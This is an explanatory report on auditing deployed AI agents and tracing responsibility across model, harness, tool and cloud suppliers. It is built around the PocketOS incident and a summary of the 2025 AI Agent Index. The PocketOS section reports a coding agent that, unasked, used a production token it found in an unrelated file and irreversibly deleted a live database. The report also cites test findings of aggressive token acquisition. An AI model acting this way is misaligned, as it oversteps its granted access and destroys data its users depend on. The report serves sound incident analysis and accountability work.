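# Auditing the Decisions of Deployed AI Agents and Tracing Responsibility Across Their Suppliers

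## What an auditor of an AI agent examines, and who supplies the parts

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as calling tools or sending messages, to reach a goal. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and screen job applicants. Few businesses build every part of an agent themselves. A shop, for example, will usually rent a model from one company, run it inside another company's software and connect it to the services of several more. Each company that provides a part is a supplier. The organisation that puts the agent into use, here the shop, is the deployer.

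An audit systematically examines a system against stated criteria, using evidence that someone else can check. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), the auditor needs a claim to test and a decision about which components the audit covers. The auditor can then weigh test results, logs and documents against the criteria. An audit may take place before release or after something has gone wrong, and some researchers call the second kind forensics.

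### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer asks for a refund on a £240 coffee machine, delivered 45 days ago, because they are disappointed with it. The shop accepts returns within 30 days. The limit was 60 days until January, and nobody deleted the old policy page.

The message first reaches the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools and turns its output into actions. The harness assembles one long text from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message, a list of available tools and the results of a search of the shop's documents, which in this case include both policy pages. It then sends the text to the company that hosts the model.

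The model cannot access the shop's systems itself, so it returns a text request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. The harness checks that the shop allows this, queries the order system, adds the answer (£240, delivered 45 days ago) to the text and sends everything to the model again. The model then returns a request to refund £240. The shop lets the agent refund up to £300 without human approval, so the harness passes the request to a payment company, which checks the shop's credentials, moves the money and returns a confirmation number. On a third call, the model writes a friendly note to the customer. The run's trace is the ordered record of its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results.

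By its own rules, the shop has just lost £240. Several companies had some part in the loss, and each had a different view of it.

| Layer | Typical supplier | What it sees | What it can change | What it can record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A model company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | The text the harness sends, and the model's output | Training, model version, built-in safeguards | Requests and outputs, where its contracts let it keep them |
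| Harness | A software vendor, or the shop's own developers | Nearly everything that passes between customer, model and tools | How the text is assembled, which checks run before a tool call | The full trace |
| Tools | A payment company, an order system | Only the requests that reach its own service | Which requests it accepts, and on what conditions | Each request, with its time and credentials |
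| Settings and data | The shop | Its orders, its complaints, and as much of the trace as the harness vendor shows it | Instructions, documents, refund limit, human approval | Past versions of instructions and documents, staff approvals |
| Infrastructure | A cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft | Traffic and machine load, usually without its meaning | Capacity and availability | Network and access logs |

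One company may fill several rows. Google, for instance, makes models and rents out servers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same set of parties, though it calls the harness "scaffolding". It also finds that they can see different amounts: whoever runs the agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the use of its own tool. A party that can see this data may not keep it. Some providers offered business customers terms under which they stored no inputs or outputs, and under Google's version at the time, it kept logs for only 72 hours.

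### Why an auditor cannot simply read the rule

A conventional refund program would contain a line such as "if more than 30 days have passed, refuse". An auditor could find that line and ask who wrote it, but the agent has no such line. Its decision logic, meaning whatever determines the action it takes, lies partly in the model's weights. These are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single one represents a returns policy. The decision logic also includes the shop's instructions, the documents the search returned, and settings such as the refund limit. Changing any one of these parts, including the weights, can change the outcome even if the others stay the same.

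IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it can decide when and how to act). An auditor can read the action-space from a configuration file, which might allow the agent to issue refunds of up to £300. It is harder to determine which refunds the agent will issue within that limit.

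The same input can also give different outputs. A language model writes its output in small pieces, each a word or part of one. At every step it gives each candidate piece a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where T is a setting called the "temperature", then draws one piece at random using those probabilities. If "refund" scores 2, "refuse" scores 1 and they are the only candidates, the agent refunds in about 73% of runs at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5. A real decision involves hundreds of such draws, and an early difference can change everything after it.

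Chance is only one obstacle to replaying an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) also lists the model version, the state of the documents and tools at the time, the hidden routing of requests between models, and any update the provider has made since. An auditor who resends the customer's message a week later and gets a refusal therefore learns little about the original incident.

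### What happened, why, and who could have stopped it

An auditor of the refund needs to establish what the agent did, why, and which company could and should have prevented it. The same questions apply to a deleted database or a rejected job application.

A good trace establishes most of what happened but may not explain why. ISACA, a professional body for auditors of information systems, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that raises its own access rights for half an hour. The investigators find no ticket and no human approval, only a log entry to the effect that the agent needed the permission for its task. ISACA argues that auditors could once rely on "who did what" but now have to establish why as well. That seems right, though auditors should be cautious about an explanation written by the agent, because it is another output of the system they are examining.

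What an auditor can examine depends on access, which someone usually has to grant. Anyone can read public documents, but the supplier decides what goes into them. Black-box access means using the product, which requires an account and terms of service that do not forbid testing. What researchers often call grey-box access covers traces and the prompts and document stores behind them, which come from the deployer or the harness vendor. White-box access covers the model's weights and intermediate calculations, which the model company controls unless it has published the weights for download. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for company records such as source code, training data and internal test results. An auditor could have the weights and still know nothing about how the company tested them. According to the same work, outsiders who want more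 than public documents from the leading model companies still depend largely on those companies' discretion.

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and lets the auditor repeat queries easily. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more. The two views conflict less than they appear to. An outsider could send the refund agent a hundred invented requests about 45-day-old purchases and show that it grants most of them, which would be a real finding but would not uncover the old policy page.

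Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how access to evidence affects what an investigator can conclude. In it, a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model provider has the weights and tuning data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has logs, prompts and documents, can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. This supports a finding of medium confidence. A regulator with only the outputs can show a harmful pattern but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs, and by then the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun wrote the case to fit their scheme, and nobody has yet tested their procedure on a body of real investigations.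 Still, it seems right that the evidence that best explains a failure is often the hardest to get for the people it harmed first. The provider's evidence in this case also incriminates the provider, so a real company in that position would have reason not to investigate thoroughly.

Regulators may have more access than this. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box or white-box access for regulators, white-box access for internal teams, and black-box access for outside researchers and users. The difference probably arises because a regulator starts with what the public can see and gets more access only if it can compel disclosure.

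### Cause, duty and liability

"Responsible" has at least three meanings in a dispute over the refund. A company is causally responsible if something it did or failed to do contributed to the loss. It has an assigned duty if a contract, a law or an agreed division of work required it to prevent the loss. European law, for example, assigns duties to companies based on their role as supplier or deployer. A company is legally liable if a court or a statute requires it to pay, which some laws do even when the company is not at fault. A company can easily be responsible in one sense but not another. For example, the shop may owe compensation for a supplier's error, and a supplier may have neglected a duty without affecting the outcome.

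Under the but-for test, the usual test for causal responsibility, an act or omission is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If the shop had deleted the old page, the agent would probably have refused. If the shop had set the limit at £200, a person would have looked at the request. If the harness vendor had built a filter for outdated documents, the old page would never have reached the model. All of these factors pass the test, as does the customer's decision to write in, because the test rules out irrelevant factors but does not rank the rest.

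The test can also miss real causes. If the shop's instructions had told the agent to refund every regular customer regardless of date, removing either the instruction or the old page alone would have left the refund in place, so the test would identify neither as a cause. One rerun of an agent also proves little. Suppose an auditor could restore the whole set-up, and got 90 refunds in 100 runs with the old page and 10 in 100 runs without it. This would show that the page made a refund far more likely, which is weaker than showing that it caused this one.

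Whether a company should have prevented the harm depends on more than causation. Most accounts of moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), also require that the person could have known the likely consequences and was free to act otherwise. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies and would divide responsibility according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concentrates responsibility on the harness, which it treats as a proxy for its author's intent. The harness has to reject false results from tools, while a user who accepts the terms takes on responsibility for safe use. Under this approach, someone who is harmed has fewer parties to hold responsible.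 The harness's author must also catch errors inside services that the author cannot inspect, which is hard to reconcile with any requirement of knowledge.

### Many hands, and then many companies

Philosophers call the difficulty of finding someone to answer for a result that many people produced the "problem of many hands". Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her argument that blame requires both a causal contribution and a fault, and that the causal contribution is hard to trace in software at four levels. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, the finished system depends on other systems, and hardware may fail in ways that look like software errors. Nissenbaum named three further barriers to accountability: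 the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and licence terms that let vendors own software while refusing liability for it.

The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and poor follow-up on accident reports among the causes. Any one of these might have been harmless on its own.

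Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem has since changed. Vendors used to build standalone components into a product and sell it, but now a group of organisations each keeps running its own component and offers it to the others as a service. The company that supplies the refund agent's model can change the model after the shop has tested it, and the companies involved may differ from one request to the next. Typically no single company controls the whole chain, and none can see all of it. Each knows its direct partners, perhaps their partners, and little beyond, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon.

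This undermines risk assessment in particular. The model company knows how it trained the model but may not know that a shop lets it issue refunds, while the shop knows about the refunds but may not know how the model was trained. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents, since some risks arise only from a particular combination of harness, tools and setting. Cobbe and colleagues add that contracts are also a problem, because large providers write terms that let them change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim liability for what customers do with it. They propose allocating accountability by what each company does in the chain, which would excuse some that supply only background services, but they offer no concrete procedure for working that out. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the documentation of who supplies whom as underdeveloped. Cooper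 and colleagues are more hopeful and regard tracing harm through reused models as a solvable technical challenge.

Chan and colleagues propose three ways to make more of the supply chain visible. An agent identifier is a label on the agent's requests, so the payment company would know that software had requested the refund and whose software it was. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks suspicious behaviour as it happens. Activity logs, held by deployers and tool providers, preserve inputs and outputs for later investigation. Each would help with a different part of the refund case. Monitoring would perhaps help least, because it catches only what someone can recognise as suspicious at the time, and a £240 refund under a £300 limit looks ordinary.

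Chan and colleagues stop short of recommending immediate adoption, largely because a full record of what an agent did for someone would reveal much about that person's life. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 ran into the same difficulty. Their example was a medical agent, which has to be auditable because its errors could be catastrophic, but whose audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest judging any record-keeping scheme by whether developers, deployers, regulators, courts and the people affected can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing personal data irrelevant to those questions.

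## The PocketOS database deletion: reconstructing an incident that involved four companies

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to handle reservations, payments and customer records. Four companies were involved. Anthropic made the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere made the harness, Cursor, a coding tool that lets a model read files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. PocketOS was the deployer and the first to be harmed.

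The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day. Railway replied the following Tuesday with Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway had other customers to reassure, so neither account is neutral, but they agree on most of the facts.

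### From a credential error to a deleted database

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software for trying out changes before customers see them, when it encountered a credential mismatch. This means roughly that a key or password was not the one a service required. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk. Crane says nobody had asked it to delete anything.

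The agent needed an API token to do that. An API is the interface through which programs send commands to a company, and a token is a string of characters showing that a command comes from an authorised account. The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it gave authority over everything in the account.

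The agent then ran a single command that sent Railway the token and an instruction to delete a volume, specified by its identifier. Railway's API accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The least clear part of the incident is why a staging task deleted production data. The agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. They may have shared it, or the agent may have picked up the wrong identifier. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains this.

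Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### The recovery, and what Railway changed

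Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post by Crane, dated 27 April, announcing that the data had been recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Cooper told ABC News the work took 30 minutes once he and Crane had connected. Crane gave the same figure. The 30 minutes cannot have started with Cooper's first reply on X, so most of the weekend remains unexplained. An auditor would want to know what Railway did in that time, because most of the harm to the rental firms happened then.

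Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. If this is right, Crane was wrong that the backups were permanently lost, although Railway's documentation had said they would be. Abdelwahab does not say which kind of backup Railway restored. Some later accounts missed the recovery. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), published on 4 May, still describes PocketOS as working from the three-month-old copy, with large gaps in its data.

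Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but deletions through the API, which used what Cooper called a "legacy endpoint", took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour wait, known as a soft delete, to the API. It also now delays the deletion of backups and has promised to make clearer how much access each token gives.

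### Applying the but-for test to four companies

An auditor has to choose which harm to analyze before applying the but-for test. The deletion and the lost weekend are separate harms, and a company could have prevented the lost weekend without preventing the deletion.

| Company | What it controlled | What it could have done | Would the harm still have happened? | Evidence it probably holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
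| Anthropic (model) | Training, testing and release of Claude Opus 4.6 | Trained the model more firmly to stop and ask before using credentials nobody gave it | Probably not, though training only lowers the odds | Training and test records; this run's inputs and outputs only if its terms allowed it to keep them |
| Anysphere (harness) | Cursor's instructions to the model, and the checks before a command runs | Held the deletion command until a person approved it | No, if that person had read the command and refused | Cursor's version and standing instructions; perhaps settings, approvals and the trace |
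| Railway (infrastructure) | Tokens, the API, backups | Applied its 48-hour wait to the API; offered a token that could manage web addresses and nothing else | The wait would have made the deletion reversible; the narrower token would have blocked it | The request and its time, the token's history, the state of the volume and its backups |
| PocketOS (deployer) | Files within the agent's reach, project rules, separation of staging from production, its own backups | Kept the token out of reach; kept a recent copy of the data with another company | Without the token, probably not; with the copy, the deletion would have done far less damage | The prompts, project rules and files, and any trace on its own computer |

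Every row of the table contains at least one change that would probably have prevented the deletion or most of its effects. The table doesn't support the many commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, who wrote as if a fault at PocketOS excused Railway and Cursor. It also doesn't show that the four companies were equally at fault. Researchers have proposed graded measures of responsibility, but these depend on how often the deletion would happen under each change, which can't be estimated from a single run.

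#### Railway's tokens and the missing delay

Crane's strongest complaints concern Railway. He wrote that its tokens had no scoping, so every token was "effectively root" and could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers account tokens, workspace tokens, and project tokens that customers can restrict to one environment, as well as a separate login system with finer permissions for outside apps. PocketOS had the broadest kind of token. Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

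Crane overstated the case on this point, but Abdelwahab's reply is weaker than it looks. The three ordinary tokens differ in which projects they can access, but nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that they differ in which operations they allow. PocketOS presumably needed to manage web addresses in production. A token restricted to production would have been enough for that, and could apparently still have deleted the volume. To rule out the deletion, Railway would have had to offer a token limited by type of operation, which Crane asked for.

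Crane also objected that the API never asked for confirmation. Several commenters thought this naive, because an agent trying to finish its task would simply have confirmed. They are probably right about an ordinary prompt, but Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person, and that might well have worked. One commenter suggested that the API first return a list of what it would delete, along with a one-time code needed to proceed, so that the model would at least have received the list before deleting anything. The 48-hour wait looks like the most dependable remedy, because it works whatever the agent does. Railway already had it on its website, so its absence from the API is hard to defend.

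#### Cursor's safeguards

Crane's case against Cursor is based on its marketing. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop commands likely to damage production systems, and the company advertised a "Plan Mode" in which an agent could only read until the user approved a plan. Crane adds that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits.

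How much this matters depends on PocketOS's settings that Friday. One commenter quoted a later post in which Crane said that the agent had been in Plan Mode, but Crane's long post describes Plan Mode without saying that it was on. If it was on, Cursor failed to do what Plan Mode was for, and Anysphere bears much more of the responsibility. If PocketOS had instead allowed the agent to run commands without approval, much of the responsibility would shift back to PocketOS. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, from a British accountancy body, adds that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data, which is also missing from his long post.

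Neither Anysphere nor Anthropic appears to have responded publicly. ABC News asked both for comment and reported no reply. Live Science had not heard back from Anthropic when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and Tom's Hardware had seen no response from either company.

#### What Anthropic knew about the model

Crane left the question of the model maker's responsibility for a later post, but there is more to say about it than the coverage suggests. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" but judged that this did not affect the decision to release. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a more specific finding from another Anthropic document, "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens"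 during internal use. The American Bazaar describes a test in which the model used a GitHub token that was not its own.

This is close to what happened at PocketOS. Anthropic could therefore have foreseen this kind of failure, if not this particular one, and so could Anysphere, which chose to offer the model. It is less clear what Anthropic could have done about it by then. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.6 took destructive actions at a rate of 40–48% in one set of coding tests, compared with 18–25% for the later model. In these "prefill" tests, a model continues from text that the testers have written for it, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, the drop suggests that a model maker can reduce the behaviour without eliminating it.

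#### The case against PocketOS

Most critics blamed the deployer. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it, had not learned what the token could do, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Many also disliked the tone of the post, which blamed two suppliers but not its author. IANS Research, a security advisory firm, published the view that the worst detail was that the agent had credentials authorising the deletion. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code.

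Crane accepted some of this. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him saying that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer". He also compared himself to a driver who has paid for airbags, crashes, and discovers that the car had none.

The comparison works better for the token than for the backups. It seems unfair to say that PocketOS decided to give the agent production access, since on Crane's account it did not know the token granted that access, and Railway admits that its page was unclear. But Railway's documentation stated what would happen to the backups, and PocketOS could have kept a second copy elsewhere without any supplier's help, as businesses that depend on their data ordinarily do. A second copy would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have spared the company most of that weekend's disruption.

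### How public records name the companies

After news coverage faded, the remaining accounts of the incident were mainly in databases and second-hand articles. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists it as incident 1469 and gives each organisation or system one or more roles. Its *PocketOS* page lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. It also lists PocketOS among those harmed, along with its customers and the car rental businesses. The "implicated systems" are Railway's API and volumes, Cursor, and Claude Opus 4.6.

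The scheme usefully lets one party be both deployer and victim, and it names the harness maker as well as the model maker. But Railway, as a company, has no role on the page. A search of the database for companies listed as developers or deployers would return the other three but miss Railway, the company that has changed its product most visibly in response. The OECD runs a similar monitor, and the AI-generated summary in its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also omits Railway. The summary includes the claim that the agent misinterpreted a routine task, which goes further than Crane does.

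Several articles get basic facts wrong:

- **The date.** Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which the AI Incident Database holds as one of its three reports, gives "Friday, April 25", a date that fell on a Saturday. Crane wrote on the Saturday about "yesterday afternoon", and the database itself correctly uses 24 April.
- **The token.** Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, has the agent finding a key to Amazon's cloud service. It was a Railway token.
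- **Who owns Cursor.** Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, has Anthropic operating Cursor, while Leib calls it Railway's. It belonged to Anysphere, though Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* mentions a possible purchase by SpaceX.

The mistakes about ownership matter most here because, if Anthropic had run Cursor, one company would have controlled both the model and the checks on its commands, and there would be no need to divide responsibility between two companies.

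### Sorting the causes and listing the missing evidence

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to investigate such cases. It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. The framework sorts the causes of an agent incident into three kinds and lists the information needed to test each.

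System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, training methods, standing instructions and harness. In this incident, they include the model's known tendency to seek out tokens and a gap in the agent's instructions. The rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is far more destructive than any command the rule listed, but the rule did not cover it because it is not a git command. Ezell and colleagues would call such an instruction underspecified.

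Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular task: how the user defined it, which tools the agent had, and what information the agent received. An overly powerful token is a standard example of what Ezell and colleagues call excessive tool access. The credential mismatch is also a contextual factor, as is whatever made a production volume look like a staging one.

The third kind, cognitive errors, covers visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe an agent's behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind. At PocketOS the agent apparently relied on a false assumption about the volume (a failure of understanding) and chose an irreversible step without considering safer ones (a failure of decision-making). It did not fail in acting, since the command worked as written.

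The framework accounts well for the deletion but less well for the lost weekend. Railway's slow response and the lack of a second backup did not cause the agent's behaviour, but they determined how much damage followed. PocketOS's habits with tokens and backups would fit under the aviation scheme's levels for supervision and organisation, but they have no obvious place among the framework's three kinds of factor.

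Ezell and colleagues propose that each incident report include the exact versions of the model and the system, settings such as temperature, basic facts about the tools, and logs with private details removed. They say developers and deployers should keep much more in case investigators ask for it. These records would cover all inputs and outputs of the model and of each component of the harness, a history of changes to the system, and details of every tool use, including how the agent gained access and the tool's state before and after. Crane's post, unusually, includes several of these details: the model, the command, the source of the token and the relevant documentation. It omits the Cursor version, the settings, the prompts before the deletion, and a list of the agent's earlier steps.

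The recommendations also barely cover a company in Railway's position, which is neither the agent's developer nor its deployer. Railway probably has good records, since it used its logs to reconstruct an intruder's requests after an unrelated break-in in October 2026 (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). Railway also cancelled every customer token then in use, so nobody can now test what the PocketOS token could do, even if PocketOS had left it active.

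Other evidence may have disappeared much sooner. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept nothing for some customers with special agreements. According to Slack's app directory, Cursor has such zero-retention terms with its model providers, and itself retains no data when a user turns on Privacy Mode. If the same terms applied to PocketOS, the only full trace may be on a computer belonging to PocketOS, a party to the dispute.

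Outsiders therefore cannot establish whether Plan Mode was on, whether anyone approved the command, which volume the agent was trying to delete, or what Railway was doing between Friday and the recovery. They also cannot tell how often the same setup would lead to a deletion. Someone might find out by restoring the project with the same versions of Cursor and the model and running the task many times against a dummy database, but they would need PocketOS to cooperate, and probably Anysphere too.

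### The "confession" as evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The reply opens by quoting a rule against guessing, written in capital letters with an expletive, and continues, "and that's exactly what I did". It then lists several failures and concludes that the agent "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this as an admission "on the record, in writing", and most headlines presented it the same way. ICAEW reports that Cursor swore at Crane, but the expletive was part of the quoted rule, which was probably PocketOS's own.

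Critics objected that a language model asked to explain itself produces whatever text plausibly follows the question. Here the question came from an upset customer, and the conversation already contained the rules and very likely the evidence that they had been broken, so an apology was likely whatever had caused the deletion. Live Science makes a similar point about AI systems' tendency to please their users. A human confession is credible partly because people seldom admit to things that could lose them their job or their liberty, and the model faced no such penalty.

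That does not make the text worthless, because some of its statements are about events, and a complete trace would settle them:

- The agent had instructions against guessing and against destructive git commands. An auditor can compare the quotations with the files. Crane says they match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's project rules.
- Nobody asked for a deletion. The user's messages would show this.
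- The agent did not check the volume's identifier or read Railway's documentation. If it had, the trace would contain a command or a page request before the deletion.

The trace can only partly support the agent's statements about its reasons. The agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging, and that it acted to fix the credential mismatch. The order of events (an error message, a search for a token, then the deletion) could fit that explanation, but it could equally fit others. The model may have mistaken the identifier for that of a disposable test volume, or it may have followed a common pattern from its training, in which developers delete a broken resource and recreate it, without making a guess at all.

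Text that the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence than text it wrote afterwards. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. If Cursor kept that reasoning in the conversation, the confession may partly repeat it. If Cursor discarded it, the model could base the confession only on its commands and their results, much as an outside reader of the log would. Crane published no earlier reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell which happened. Even reasoning written at the time can mislead. Ezell and colleagues note that experiments have found it does not always reflect what produced the model's answer.

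The claim about "every principle" is a judgement, which the trace could not confirm. If the agent guessed, it broke the quoted rule against guessing. It broke the other rule only if the ban on destructive git commands also covers cloud storage, as the agent assumed in its confession. A lawyer for Anysphere might read that rule more narrowly, but then Cursor's instructions would not have forbidden the deletion at all.

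## The AI Agent Index: what suppliers disclose about thirty deployed agents

Much of the evidence about the PocketOS deletion stayed with the companies involved. An auditor who cannot get such evidence has to start with what suppliers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much suppliers publish about 30 prominent agents. It was published in February 2026 and describes each product as of 31 December 2025, so some entries are probably out of date.

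### How the researchers chose and checked the entries

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents, compared the list with existing directories, and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited supervision, pursue broad goals, adapt to new tasks and make changes outside the conversation, such as editing files. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. The product or its developer had to be prominent, for example with 10,000 online searches or a company valuation of $1 billion. The final 30 are 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work.

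These rules exclude single-purpose products, such as software that only screens job applicants, and anything a company builds for its own use. The Index could therefore cover the platform a shop uses to build its refund agent, but not the refund agent itself.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all. The fields cover the product, the company behind it, its technical design, human control, interaction with other systems, and safety. Each researcher filled in the same group of fields for all 30 agents, which helps keep the entries consistent. A second person reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. The researchers then screened the entries with an AI model and gave the companies four weeks to correct them. About 23% replied in some form, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Most entries therefore depend on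 the researchers' reading of public documents.

### What the companies disclosed

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Most of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8%). Business platforms had the highest share of empty safety fields (66%) and chat assistants the lowest (44%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

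Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the case studies counts only two, an inconsistency that the checking missed.) Other developers relied on evaluations of the underlying model or published none. An evaluation of a model is weak evidence of what happens once a harness gives it a payment tool and permission to use it. Developers had published capability test scores for nine agents, so they seem more willing to report capability results than safety results.

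Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" where they saw no public information and "none" where they had confirmed absence, so "none found" does not show that a company did no testing. Entries that do report a safeguard are also limited evidence, because the researchers used some products' demos but ran no experiments on how the agents behaved. For example, Cursor's documentation described guardrails against destructive commands, and an index of this kind would have recorded them whether or not they worked.

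### Monitoring, identification and accountability

An auditor investigating an incident needs a trace of what the agent did, and the Index gives some idea of how often one might exist. Ten of the 30 agents showed users a detailed record of their actions along with the model's reasoning. Six more showed a summary of the reasoning without the details of tool calls. Even a detailed display helps an auditor only if someone saved it. For many of the business platforms, the researchers could not tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs. This is worrying because these products are the most likely to act on a company's records with nobody watching.

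Few of the agents had a reliable version of the identifier that Chan and colleagues proposed to help companies that receive an agent's requests. Seven had published stable labels and network addresses that a website could check, while six used labels resembling those of the Chrome browser. In a payment company's log, a request from one of those six might look like a person clicking a button. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so a website could use a published key to confirm their origin. The signature would not establish who had asked for the action or why. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

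Staufer and colleagues examined three products more closely, and the differences between them matter for responsibility:

- **ChatGPT Agent.** OpenAI supplies both the model and the harness, and asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase. An auditor could put most questions to one company.
- **Perplexity Comet.** This browser agent carries on without approval once a user has given it a task. The researchers found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it. Amazon complained that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and the dispute went to court.
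- **HubSpot Breeze.** Businesses create agents by filling in templates, and HubSpot's software automatically selects a model from OpenAI. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. The company reports an outside security test but gives no methods or results.

Breeze is the closest of the three to the refund agent. Approval is on by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts automatically and acts without approval. If such an agent caused harm, HubSpot could point to the customer's settings, and the customer could point to a model it did not choose. The public documents would not settle who was responsible, because they describe the available options but not which ones the customer selected.

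### Three model families behind most of the products

Nearly all the indexed agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The exceptions are mainly from Chinese developers with their own models. Staufer and colleagues point out that a price rise, an outage or a decline in safety at one model company could affect many products at once.

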